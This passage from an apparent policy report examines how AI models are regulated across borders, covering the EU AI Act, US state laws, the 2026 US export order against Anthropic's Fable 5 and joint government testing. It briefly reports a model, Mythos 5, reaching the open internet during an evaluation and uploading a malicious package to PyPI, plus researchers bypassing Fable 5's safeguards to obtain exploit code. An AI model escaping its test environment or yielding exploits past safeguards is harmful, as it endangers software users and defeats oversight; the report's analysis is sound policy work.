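The committee has postponed the vote more than once. *Tesla FSD* (Tessier, 2026) reports that a draft agenda the European Commission published on 26 November mentions a possible vote on 15 December. The *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, also describes a vote that day as possible. As of early December, FSD was provisionally legal in at least 12 EU countries, and the EU as a whole had not decided.

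The Danish road authority says that if the committee rejects the application, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and the other national approvals lapse with it. If the committee approves it, Sweden and any other country that votes against must admit the system anyway. Approval would also affect other carmakers, because the Commission would then have to propose changes to the general rules on such systems, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. ETSC objects that the committee meets in private, so outsiders can't ask questions or respond to the evidence.

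### Choosing among Europe's AI testing schemes

The AI Act may give developers another choice of regulator. As adopted in 2024, it required every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2026. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under official supervision for a limited time before selling it. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which developers pick the country with the most convenient interpretation of the Act. Governments have some reason to accommodate these developers because they hope a good sandbox will attract AI companies.

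Companies gain only a limited advantage by choosing a lenient sandbox. Ahern notes that a sandbox can't relax the law, and that taking part in one doesn't create a presumption that a product complies with the Act. The company still has to complete the assessment the Act requires. Ahern is at least as worried that companies will avoid sandboxes because they find them unattractive.

But for many high-risk AI systems, the developer carries out that assessment itself. The sandbox may then be the only time an official examines the product before launch. Other authorities must also give favourable weight to the report a company receives when it leaves the sandbox. A generous report from one country could therefore make it easier to bring the product to market in the others. Ahern identifies this as a risk but gives no example of a company using a report this way.

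### Conditions under which recognition held up

Common standards are necessary, but they don't stop a lenient reviewer from applying them badly. Drug regulators in Project Orbis can examine the same file because companies prepare it in an internationally agreed format. Recognising other countries' tests of frontier AI models would require something similar. Yet PIP's certifier, the Irish data-protection authority and RDW all worked under laws that were the same across the EU.

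Someone therefore has to check the reviewers. After the 737 MAX crashes, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined how the FAA had certified the aircraft, and found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to judge it. The joint inspections check notified bodies routinely, before a disaster happens. In the Tesla case, the other member states could question RDW in committee, which is a weaker check than inspecting its work.

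Regulators also need to learn about accidents and warnings in other countries. The FDA inspected PIP's factory in 2000, when the company wanted to sell saline implants in America, and sent it a warning letter about its manufacturing. PIP continued to sell implants in Europe for ten years. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The public learned of that estimate only in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. ETSC wants independent investigators to examine crashes involving cars with driver assistance and publish their findings, so that other regulators can learn from them.

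The right to refuse another country's approval matters most when a country discovers that the other's review was poor. Some countries use this right routinely. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, publishes a list of approvals for vehicles made in small numbers that other EU states granted and Finland declined to recognise. But refusal brings back some of the delay and duplicated work that recognition was supposed to remove, so a country that refuses everything gains nothing from the arrangement.

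A regulator also needs staff who can tell when to refuse another country's approval. EASA could take over the review of the 737 MAX because it already employed the engineers and test pilots who certify Airbus aircraft. A small country that has saved money by relying on other countries' reviews may have the same legal right to refuse but lack staff with the expertise to use it.

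## Can a country's law reach a model first released elsewhere?

A country can make foreign companies follow its rules as a condition of selling there, as the EU does with its AI Act, but it can seldom stop them from selling somewhere else first. California and New York have instead passed laws that apply to the largest developers and depend less on where they release a model. Neither approach deals well with models that a company uses only in-house, models that anyone can download, or people who use a service from a country where the company doesn't offer it.

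### How the AI Act reaches foreign companies

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems. A system is a model plus whatever people need in order to use it, such as a chat window. A company based outside the EU comes under the Act in either of these cases:

- It places a model or a system on the EU market.
- Its system stays abroad, but somebody uses the system's output in the EU.

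Under the current text of *Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the output rule covers systems but not models. The special duties on makers of general-purpose models therefore apply only if they release a model in the EU.

According to the preamble in the Council of the EU's 2024 text, the output rule is meant to prevent "circumvention". The preamble describes a European company that hires a foreign one to do high-risk work with AI. For instance, a German employer might send job applications to a contractor in India whose software ranks the candidates. The Act would apply to the contractor even though it never sells the software in Germany. The preamble limits the rule to output "intended" for use in the EU, while Article 2 requires only that somebody uses the output there. A company whose output reached Europe by accident could therefore dispute its responsibility.

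Placing a model on the EU market can mean offering it through an API, a cloud service or a public repository, even free of charge, according to European Commission examples listed by the law firm Freshfields. If another firm builds a product on the model and sells it in the EU, the original developer still has duties under EU law unless it has expressly excluded the EU market, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Meta's Llama 4 licence may not count as such an exclusion, because it bars developers in the EU from using the model but allows people there to use finished products built on it.

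### Duties before and after a European release

The heaviest duties fall on models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model has to take these steps:

1. Notify the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so this can happen before training ends.
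2. Before the EU release, test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.
3. Give the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the risks and explains why the developer considers them acceptable.
4. After the release, keep assessing the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

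Much of the detail comes from a voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the Code must complete its risk process before releasing a new model of this kind in the EU or significantly updating an existing one. The law firm Kennedys also says the full risk assessment comes before release. Under the Code, developers should submit the Model Report by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if they have already sent an interim version. Developers who don't sign the Code must tell the Commission how else they intend to comply.

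None of this is pre-market review, because the developer does not need the AI Office's approval and can do all the testing itself. Since August 2026, however, the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models and order recalls, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

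The EU AI Act does not forbid releasing a model earlier outside the EU, for instance in Kenya. The AI Office might already know about the model by then, but it could not stop the launch there.

The Act may also do little to inform European regulators about harm in Kenya. A company that sells a high-risk system in the EU must report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred, which leaves no authority to notify about an accident in Nairobi. The separate duty on makers of the most capable models does not mention where an incident occurs, so it could cover incidents abroad, but the Act requires these companies to assess risks "at Union level". European regulators could then miss early warnings like those that made some drugs safer in countries that got them later.

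### The Act's timetable

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed much of the Act but not the duties on general-purpose models. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards, without which companies could not be sure how to comply.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models begin |
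| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties for new models |
| 2 August 2027 | The AI Office can enforce them for models that were on the EU market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and toys |

SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives the separate enforcement years for new and existing models.

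The postponement gives some companies a reason to launch in the EU sooner. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system there before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties unless it significantly changes the design. A maker of hiring software could therefore avoid the duties by launching in November 2027 instead of January 2028, choosing a date for its weaker rules as other companies might choose a country. The advantage is smaller for software that needs frequent changes, and it ends in August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

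The amendments also make it harder for companies to choose a lenient regulator within the EU. Under data-protection law, a company's choice of headquarters largely determines which national authority leads. By contrast, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including AI in medical devices and systems that banks provide.

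### California and New York regulate the developer

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found the two laws nearly identical in many places. Both require a large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, before deploying each new frontier model, a report on that model.

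Both laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, which could be a customer in any country. Read literally, SB 53 would require a San Francisco company to publish its report before a launch in Kenya, even if no Californian could use the model yet. It would therefore cover the early foreign release that the AI Act allows. But the company writes the report itself, and nobody in California has to approve it.

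The laws differ in several ways that affect what officials learn:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Must large developers register? | No | Yes, and renew every two years |
| Protection for employees who report concerns | Yes, for staff who work on serious safety risks | None in the Act |
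| Link to the state | No similar limit in the definition of deployment | The model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

A company with an office or customers in New York easily meets the territorial limit in that state's law. A foreign developer with no business in New York or California would be much harder to reach, however the laws are worded. American courts also restrict how far a state can control business outside its borders, so California might have to defend its law in court if it punished a company over a launch in Kenya.

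SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress considered a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the federal government would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to block either act.

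California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with a yearly turnover of $50 billion. The EU can fine the same company up to 3% of its turnover, or $1.5 billion. If the AI Office is willing to impose such fines, the EU has more influence than California over a developer's decisions, even though EU law doesn't cover the earlier launch abroad.

### Why one strict market can change products everywhere

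A law can affect people in other countries without applying there. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect". Companies meet the EU's rules because they want access to its large, rich market. If making a separate product for Europe is expensive, they sell the European version everywhere. Bradford says the EU must also have strict rules and be able to enforce them, and the people it protects must not be able to move easily to a more lenient place. Customers may also expect the same product wherever they live, and a company that gives some of them a less safe version risks bad publicity.

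Whether a company follows European rules everywhere can depend on the cost of making a separate version for Europe. Suppose European sales are worth 100 to a company, following European rules costs 20 in Europe, and following them elsewhere as well would cost another 30 in lost sales.

| Case | European rules everywhere | Separate European version | Stay out of Europe | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
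| A separate version costs 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 | European rules everywhere |
| A separate version costs 5 | 50 | 75 | 0 | Separate European version |
| A separate version costs 50, and following the rules in Europe costs 120 | −50 | −70 | 0 | Stay out |

Only in the first case do people outside Europe get the protection of its rules.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's idea to AI in a 2022 report for GovAI, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They tentatively expected parts of the EU's planned law to change products abroad, especially the high-risk systems of large American companies. They also expected other governments to copy parts of the law. They pointed out that the cost of a separate version depends on how early in development a company has to split its product. A rule about training data could force a company to train a second model, while a rule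 about labels may require only a change to its European website.

Their main prediction remains untested, because the duties on high-risk systems won't begin until December 2027. The record of staggered releases offers a partial test, with mixed results. Most models reach Europe and the United States at the same time. When that happens, any testing a developer does to satisfy the EU comes before the release everywhere else too. Kenyans benefit from it, although the EU has no power over what a company sells in Kenya. But simultaneous releases don't prove that European law changed the models, because companies might have done the same tests anyway.

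The Brussels effect looks weaker when a law concerns one feature rather than the whole model. Apple sells the same phones in Europe and America but can switch Siri AI off in just one of those markets. X announced limits on Grok's images that vary with local law. Geoblocking a feature costs much less than training a second model, so these companies could respond to a strict rule without changing what users elsewhere got.

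Changes made for a strict market can also come too late for users elsewhere. Even if Google released worldwide every change it made to Bard for the Irish authority, users elsewhere had already been using the earlier version. And companies do not always adapt to Europe's rules. The device makers, for example, turned to the United States instead.

Regulators outside the EU can also change what a company does elsewhere, as when California's freeway ban led Waymo to pause freeway rides everywhere. All its cars shared the same software, and a company would find it hard to explain why a safety fault was acceptable in Texas. A strict regulator is more likely to help people elsewhere when it finds a fault in the shared product than when it objects to a feature the company can switch off locally.

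### Models that companies use in-house

A developer can use a model for months before releasing it anywhere, or never release it, so laws triggered by a release may not apply.

Models used in-house can be riskier than the public versions. Kwon and Casper explain that developers often give their researchers versions that comply with any request. An in-house model may also be able to read confidential code, change it and start training other models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. But using a model in-house first also lets a company find faults before customers in any country encounter them, which could reduce its need to test the model in a country with weaker safety review.

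Kwon and Casper looked for gaps in four sets of rules: the AI Act with its Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

The EU's AI Act leaves unclear which in-house uses it covers. It applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use" in the EU, which Kwon and Casper take to include in-house use there. The preamble exempts models that serve purely internal purposes, provided that they aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when it affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act might therefore cover an unreleased model that a social network uses to decide which Europeans to ban. It probably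 wouldn't cover a model that only helps engineers in California design its successor, unless the company also used or sold that model in Europe.

The American state laws explicitly require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Developers must also review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" in-house. Neither law defines that word, so each company has to judge when ordinary research has become extensive use.

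The timing of checks is another problem, because companies release public models in distinct versions but can change an in-house model every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then keeps training and connecting to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single change counted as a new model under the company's own criteria. The EU's Code requires an update when a model's abilities change materially, but again the developer decides what is material.

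Regulators may also not know that an in-house model exists. Users, journalists and rivals can discover faults in a chatbot once it is released, but not in a model they have never used. In Europe, the detailed Model Report is due only when a developer places the model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, officials mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. The proposed federal law would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register helps with that, though it lists only developers, not their models.

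Kwon and Casper compare this with medicine. Although oversight of drug trials abroad has gaps, a company normally has to tell a regulator about a drug years before selling it, while AI companies have few such duties.

Their study examines the wording of laws, mostly before anyone had enforced them, so it can't show how often in-house models escape oversight in practice or whether this has caused harm. They also acknowledge that broad rules on internal use could burden harmless research. But companies now have strong commercial reasons to use their most capable models in-house first, so a law that applies only once a model is publicly released may come too late.

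### Downloadable models and users abroad

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people in every country can download them immediately. Under the EU's AI Act, this counts as placing the model on the EU market if the developer does it as part of a commercial activity. The Act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, such as the technical file for regulators. If a model poses a systemic risk, its developer loses that exemption and must also test the model, reduce its risks and report incidents.

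Mistakes are much harder to correct once a developer has released a model for download. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a chatbot can change the version on its own servers, but it can't change or retrieve copies of a model that other people have downloaded, even if the AI Office orders it to. The Act's preamble gives this difficulty as a reason for developers to notify the AI Office early when they plan to publish a model.

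A licence like Llama 4's can deny Europeans permission to use the weights, which may deter businesses that worry about lawsuits. But the files are the same everywhere. If a developer in a country without safety rules publishes a dangerous model, stricter countries can punish local misuse and perhaps fine the developer if it has assets there, but they can't delay the model's release to their own citizens until it is safer.

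Geoblocking is also imperfect. Companies have limited information about where their users are, so some people will get into a service from countries where it isn't offered. EU law generally covers products sold online if the seller targets customers in the Union, so a company that blocks European users and doesn't advertise to them has a good argument that it hasn't placed its product on the EU market. Europeans who use it anyway may have a product whose maker has met none of the European requirements. These users are hard to count, because a company that could reliably identify them would have blocked them.

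The output rule might cover some of what these services produce. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned companies from placing on the market systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if the systems are meant for this or lack reasonable safeguards. Suppose a service available only outside the EU makes such an image of a woman in Lyon, and the user posts it where her neighbours can see it. She is harmed in the EU, but the company could argue that it neither offered the service there nor intended the image to be used there. The ban is only days old, so courts have not had time to settle the question.

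## What happens when the developer's own government controls the release?

Foreign regulators can seldom stop a developer from launching a model elsewhere first, but the developer's own government can. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at first. The government tried to keep the models at home while foreigners waited, whereas a company avoiding review would release a risky product abroad first.

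### The order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The organisations were mainly American companies, banks and government agencies, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, though Britain's AI Security Institute could also test the model.

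Trusted access of this kind staggers a release by customer rather than by country, but it can still leave whole countries waiting if most of the trusted customers are in one place.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that put the government at the front of the queue. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme:

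1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
2. The developer gives federal agencies access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order states that none of this authorises a compulsory licence or permit. It aims to protect American computer systems and intellectual property and to advance American AI. It doesn't mention the safety of users in other countries.

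### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. The public got Fable 5, which blocks requests that look like hacking. A small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, for defensive work.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order still allowed to use them.

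The department's letter didn't explain the danger in detail. According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the bypass narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It argued that if such a finding were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything new. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a law with a clear and fair procedure. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, later reported that every model it tested, including the Chinese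 model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code.

Before the launch, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers joined Anthropic in spending thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. They found no method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. But nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass would have to be to justify government action, so the tests could not settle whether the model was fit for release.

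Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. With the government's approval, it restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign and American users all got the new filter because they used the same product. In return for permission to restore its models, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future ones and prompt warning of serious misuse.

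The suspension also showed that a country can lose access to a model after launch, which would not appear in a count of late releases. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the suspension the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It advised companies to check which of their internal tools relied on the two models. A Nigerian firm that had built a product on Fable 5 would have had to switch to another model overnight.

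Safety may not have been the government's only motive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, describes a dispute that began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this history made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a company the government disliked. But the government also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, which suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general.

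### Why launching abroad first offers no escape

The AI Act leaves a company free to launch elsewhere first, but an export control applies to the model and its developer even when the launch is abroad. If Anthropic had tried to launch Fable 5 in Kenya while the order was in force, it would have needed a licence.

American drug makers once got around a similar export ban by making unapproved drugs in foreign factories. An AI company would find this harder. Copying a finished model to a foreign data centre would probably count as an export, so the company would have to train the model abroad from the start.

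The government's power over foreign users rests on a disputed reading of export law, as *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains in the Harvard Law Review. The Commerce Department can tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that it now needs a licence to export something. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, and never receives the model's weights or code.

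The department's own 2016 rule doesn't count potential access to a technology as a release, and officials have regarded cloud computing as a service that the export rules don't cover. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote on X that he had no words for a government that would sell AI chips to China but keep its best models from Britain.

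The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on huge numbers of the original's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of extracting Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The Harvard essay doubts that this is enough, since giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program isn't an export under the rules, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct the source code from it.

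A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order on similar grounds. If a court agreed, an American developer might again be free to serve foreign customers first using servers in the United States, and the government would have to rely on requests or a new law.

### The approved customers for GPT-5.6

The government made a request of OpenAI rather than giving it an order. The company had been showing the government GPT-5.6, a family of three models, for about a month and had planned an open launch. On 26 June it released a limited preview instead. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that officials approved each of the roughly 20 companies that took part. AFP reported that the preview was confined to the United States.

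The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the center's questions, according to Quartz (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. After the government approved a broad launch, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview started.

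In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, security teams and partners abroad. OpenAI said it had agreed because it thought cooperating was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

Legally, this wasn't pre-market review, because OpenAI could have refused, but in practice both OpenAI and Anthropic waited for the government's permission. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank firmly opposes the administration, but the officials' own language supports its point. When the Commerce Department lifted the order on Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked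 with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*.

Neither company chose the order of release, so neither case is review avoidance. The first people exposed were also at home rather than abroad. Customers in the home country tried GPT-5.6 while OpenAI was still learning how well its safeguards worked, and foreigners could then get a model that had been through that trial. This may have benefited foreigners only a little, since 20 vetted companies are unlikely to misuse a model in the ways the public will.

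### Europe's wait for Mythos 5

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait much longer than OpenAI's customers. Before the export order, Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA into Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June, but the agency's access became public only on 10 September. The three months in the title of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) are counted from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. The wait was five months from the original Mythos announcement in April.

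The export order directly explains only part of the wait, since it was in force for 18 of the 93 days between 9 June and 10 September. But when it ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over access for other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. The government may therefore have prolonged the wait after the order ended. Anthropic and ENISA may also have needed the time to agree on terms.

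OpenAI and Anthropic are under the same government but treated the same foreign agency, ENISA, quite differently. OpenAI gave ENISA access to its next model, GPT-6 Astra, within about a week of the launch on 3 September. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI was about to sell Astra to ordinary subscribers, while Mythos 5 had never been on general sale. Still, Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had also received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber before it got Mythos 5.

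Waiting for a hacking model is different from waiting for a chatbot. When Google held back Bard, Europeans missed a useful product but also avoided its faults. Someone with access to Mythos 5 could use it against a Portuguese hospital whether or not anyone in Portugal had it, so the hospital gains nothing from Portugal getting access late. It also loses the chance to find its own weaknesses first. It may still benefit when an American company uses the model to repair software that the hospital also runs.

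Limiting the customers also does not contain every risk. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes an incident in which Mythos 5 reached the open internet during a misconfigured evaluation and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Anthropic disclosed the incident the day before the European Commission confirmed ENISA's access.

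It is unclear what ENISA can do with that access. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which version of Mythos 5 the agency is testing, or what would happen if it found a serious fault. The Commission also hasn't said whether its new enforcement powers under the AI Act, which began in August, helped secure the agreement.

### An unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the government had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline, but would not disclose what was in it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

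Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed people briefed on White House meetings about it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, and everyone who uses them is logged. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product, which makes the results more relevant to what customers will get but leaves less time to fix a fundamental fault.

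CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished in September. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, those governments will have to trust an American review whose standards they can't read. But some sharing has continued. ENISA got both of its September models after the framework was complete, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December that it had tested a version of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.2 before release.

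The later releases were staged mainly by type of customer. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying subscribers and developers "in the coming days". OpenAI reserved Astra's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. It had already slowed the release to add safety tests, after finding that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk rules. A company can therefore delay a model because of its own assessment, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the government's framework contributed to the delay.

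Google has a similar programme, Fairwind, for selected cloud customers, government agencies and security firms. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says it is meant to give "high-priority defenders", including health-care and telecommunications providers, a head start. In late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among AI models, when only selected users had access to it.

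A developer could admit a hospital network in Kenya to these programmes as readily as one in Ohio. But if the developer has to agree the list of participants with its own government, as the American order envisages, foreign hospitals depend on officials who have no duty to protect them.

### Whom home control leaves unprotected

The American scheme checks what people might do with a model, especially to American computers, rather than what the model might do to its users. For example, the order against Anthropic would have left Americans free to use Fable 5 with the same weakness that worried officials, whereas a law meant to protect users would have protected them first. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice in Swahili could easily pass a test of hacking ability.

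Trump's AI framework also doesn't cover developers in other countries. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). China's own rules exempt services offered only abroad. If Anthropic's tests are right, a foreigner who lost access to Fable 5 in June could have used Kimi K2.7 to find the same flaws. Long American delays could push foreign customers towards such models, regardless of what safety checks their makers had done.

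Because the scheme excludes open models, an American developer could also avoid its 30-day review by publishing its model's weights. The framework explicitly avoids restricting open models after release, and an export-law exception for widely distributed software might protect the developer. But the developer would be giving away the product it hoped to sell, which is a lot to give up to save 30 days.

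## Could several countries share one review of an AI model?

Governments have tested AI models together, but no country appears to have accepted another's review of a general-purpose model in place of its own. The joint tests gave nobody the power to stop a release. The main proposals of 2026 would set up an American review that other countries might later join or copy. They differ in when the review begins, which determines whether a company could still launch abroad first.

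### What the government institutes have tested

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have sometimes worked together. In late 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute ran its own tests of skills such as biology and hacking, and they published the results together. Both found that publicly known tricks could get past Claude's safeguards. Anthropic had already been selling the model for four weeks when their report on Claude came out.

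Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). When the American one did so, it also took on the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That would make it an awkward partner in a review that let foreign governments hold back American models.

In autumn 2024 the United States announced an international network of such institutes. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They ran three joint exercises in the first year:

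| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| General abilities, 2024 | Led by the US, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1, on academic knowledge, invented answers and several languages | Small differences in method changed the scores |
| Languages, 2025 | All members except the US | Two downloadable models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts about crime, privacy and similar harms | Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and automated graders were not always reliable |
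| Agents, 2025 | All members except the US | Whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out hacking tasks | Mainly lessons about how to run such tests |

None of these exercises measured how often the institutes would agree on whether a model is safe enough to release. The institutes were trying to improve their methods, and Llama 3.1 had already been public for months by then.

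Two institutes with identical methods could still disagree by chance. Suppose a model passes if it gives a dangerous answer to no more than 10% of prompts, and its true rate is 12%. An institute that tries 200 prompts would wrongly pass it more than 20% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the chance falls to about 0.3%. More prompts don't help when the institutes word them differently or grade answers by different standards, which was the problem in 2024.

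None of this testing can stop a release by itself, because developers take part voluntarily and can launch a model regardless of what the testers find. The US government used export controls to cut off Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Certificates from outside the EU

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to a shared review with legal force. It lets a certifier based outside the EU do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with the certifier's country and the certifier meets the Act's requirements or equivalent ones. Under such an agreement, a Canadian certifier could examine a high-risk system in Toronto, and its certificate would allow the system to be sold throughout the EU.

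The EU does not appear to have an agreement in force with any other country on certifying AI systems under the AI Act. It has agreements with several countries, including Canada, Japan and the United States, on certifying products such as telecoms equipment, but it signed them long before the Act. Such agreements can also stop working if they are not updated. Switzerland lost easy access to the EU market for its medical devices in 2021 because the two sides had not updated their agreement when the EU's new device law took effect.

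A certifier can keep a product out of the EU by refusing it a certificate, at least until the maker fixes the product or persuades another certifier. But Article 39 would apply only to the high-risk systems that need an outside certificate, and general-purpose models don't need one. It would also have no effect on a launch in a country that doesn't require a certificate.

### Hassabis's standards body

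Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American reviewer in July 2026. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight and gets its money from the industry. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes two stages:

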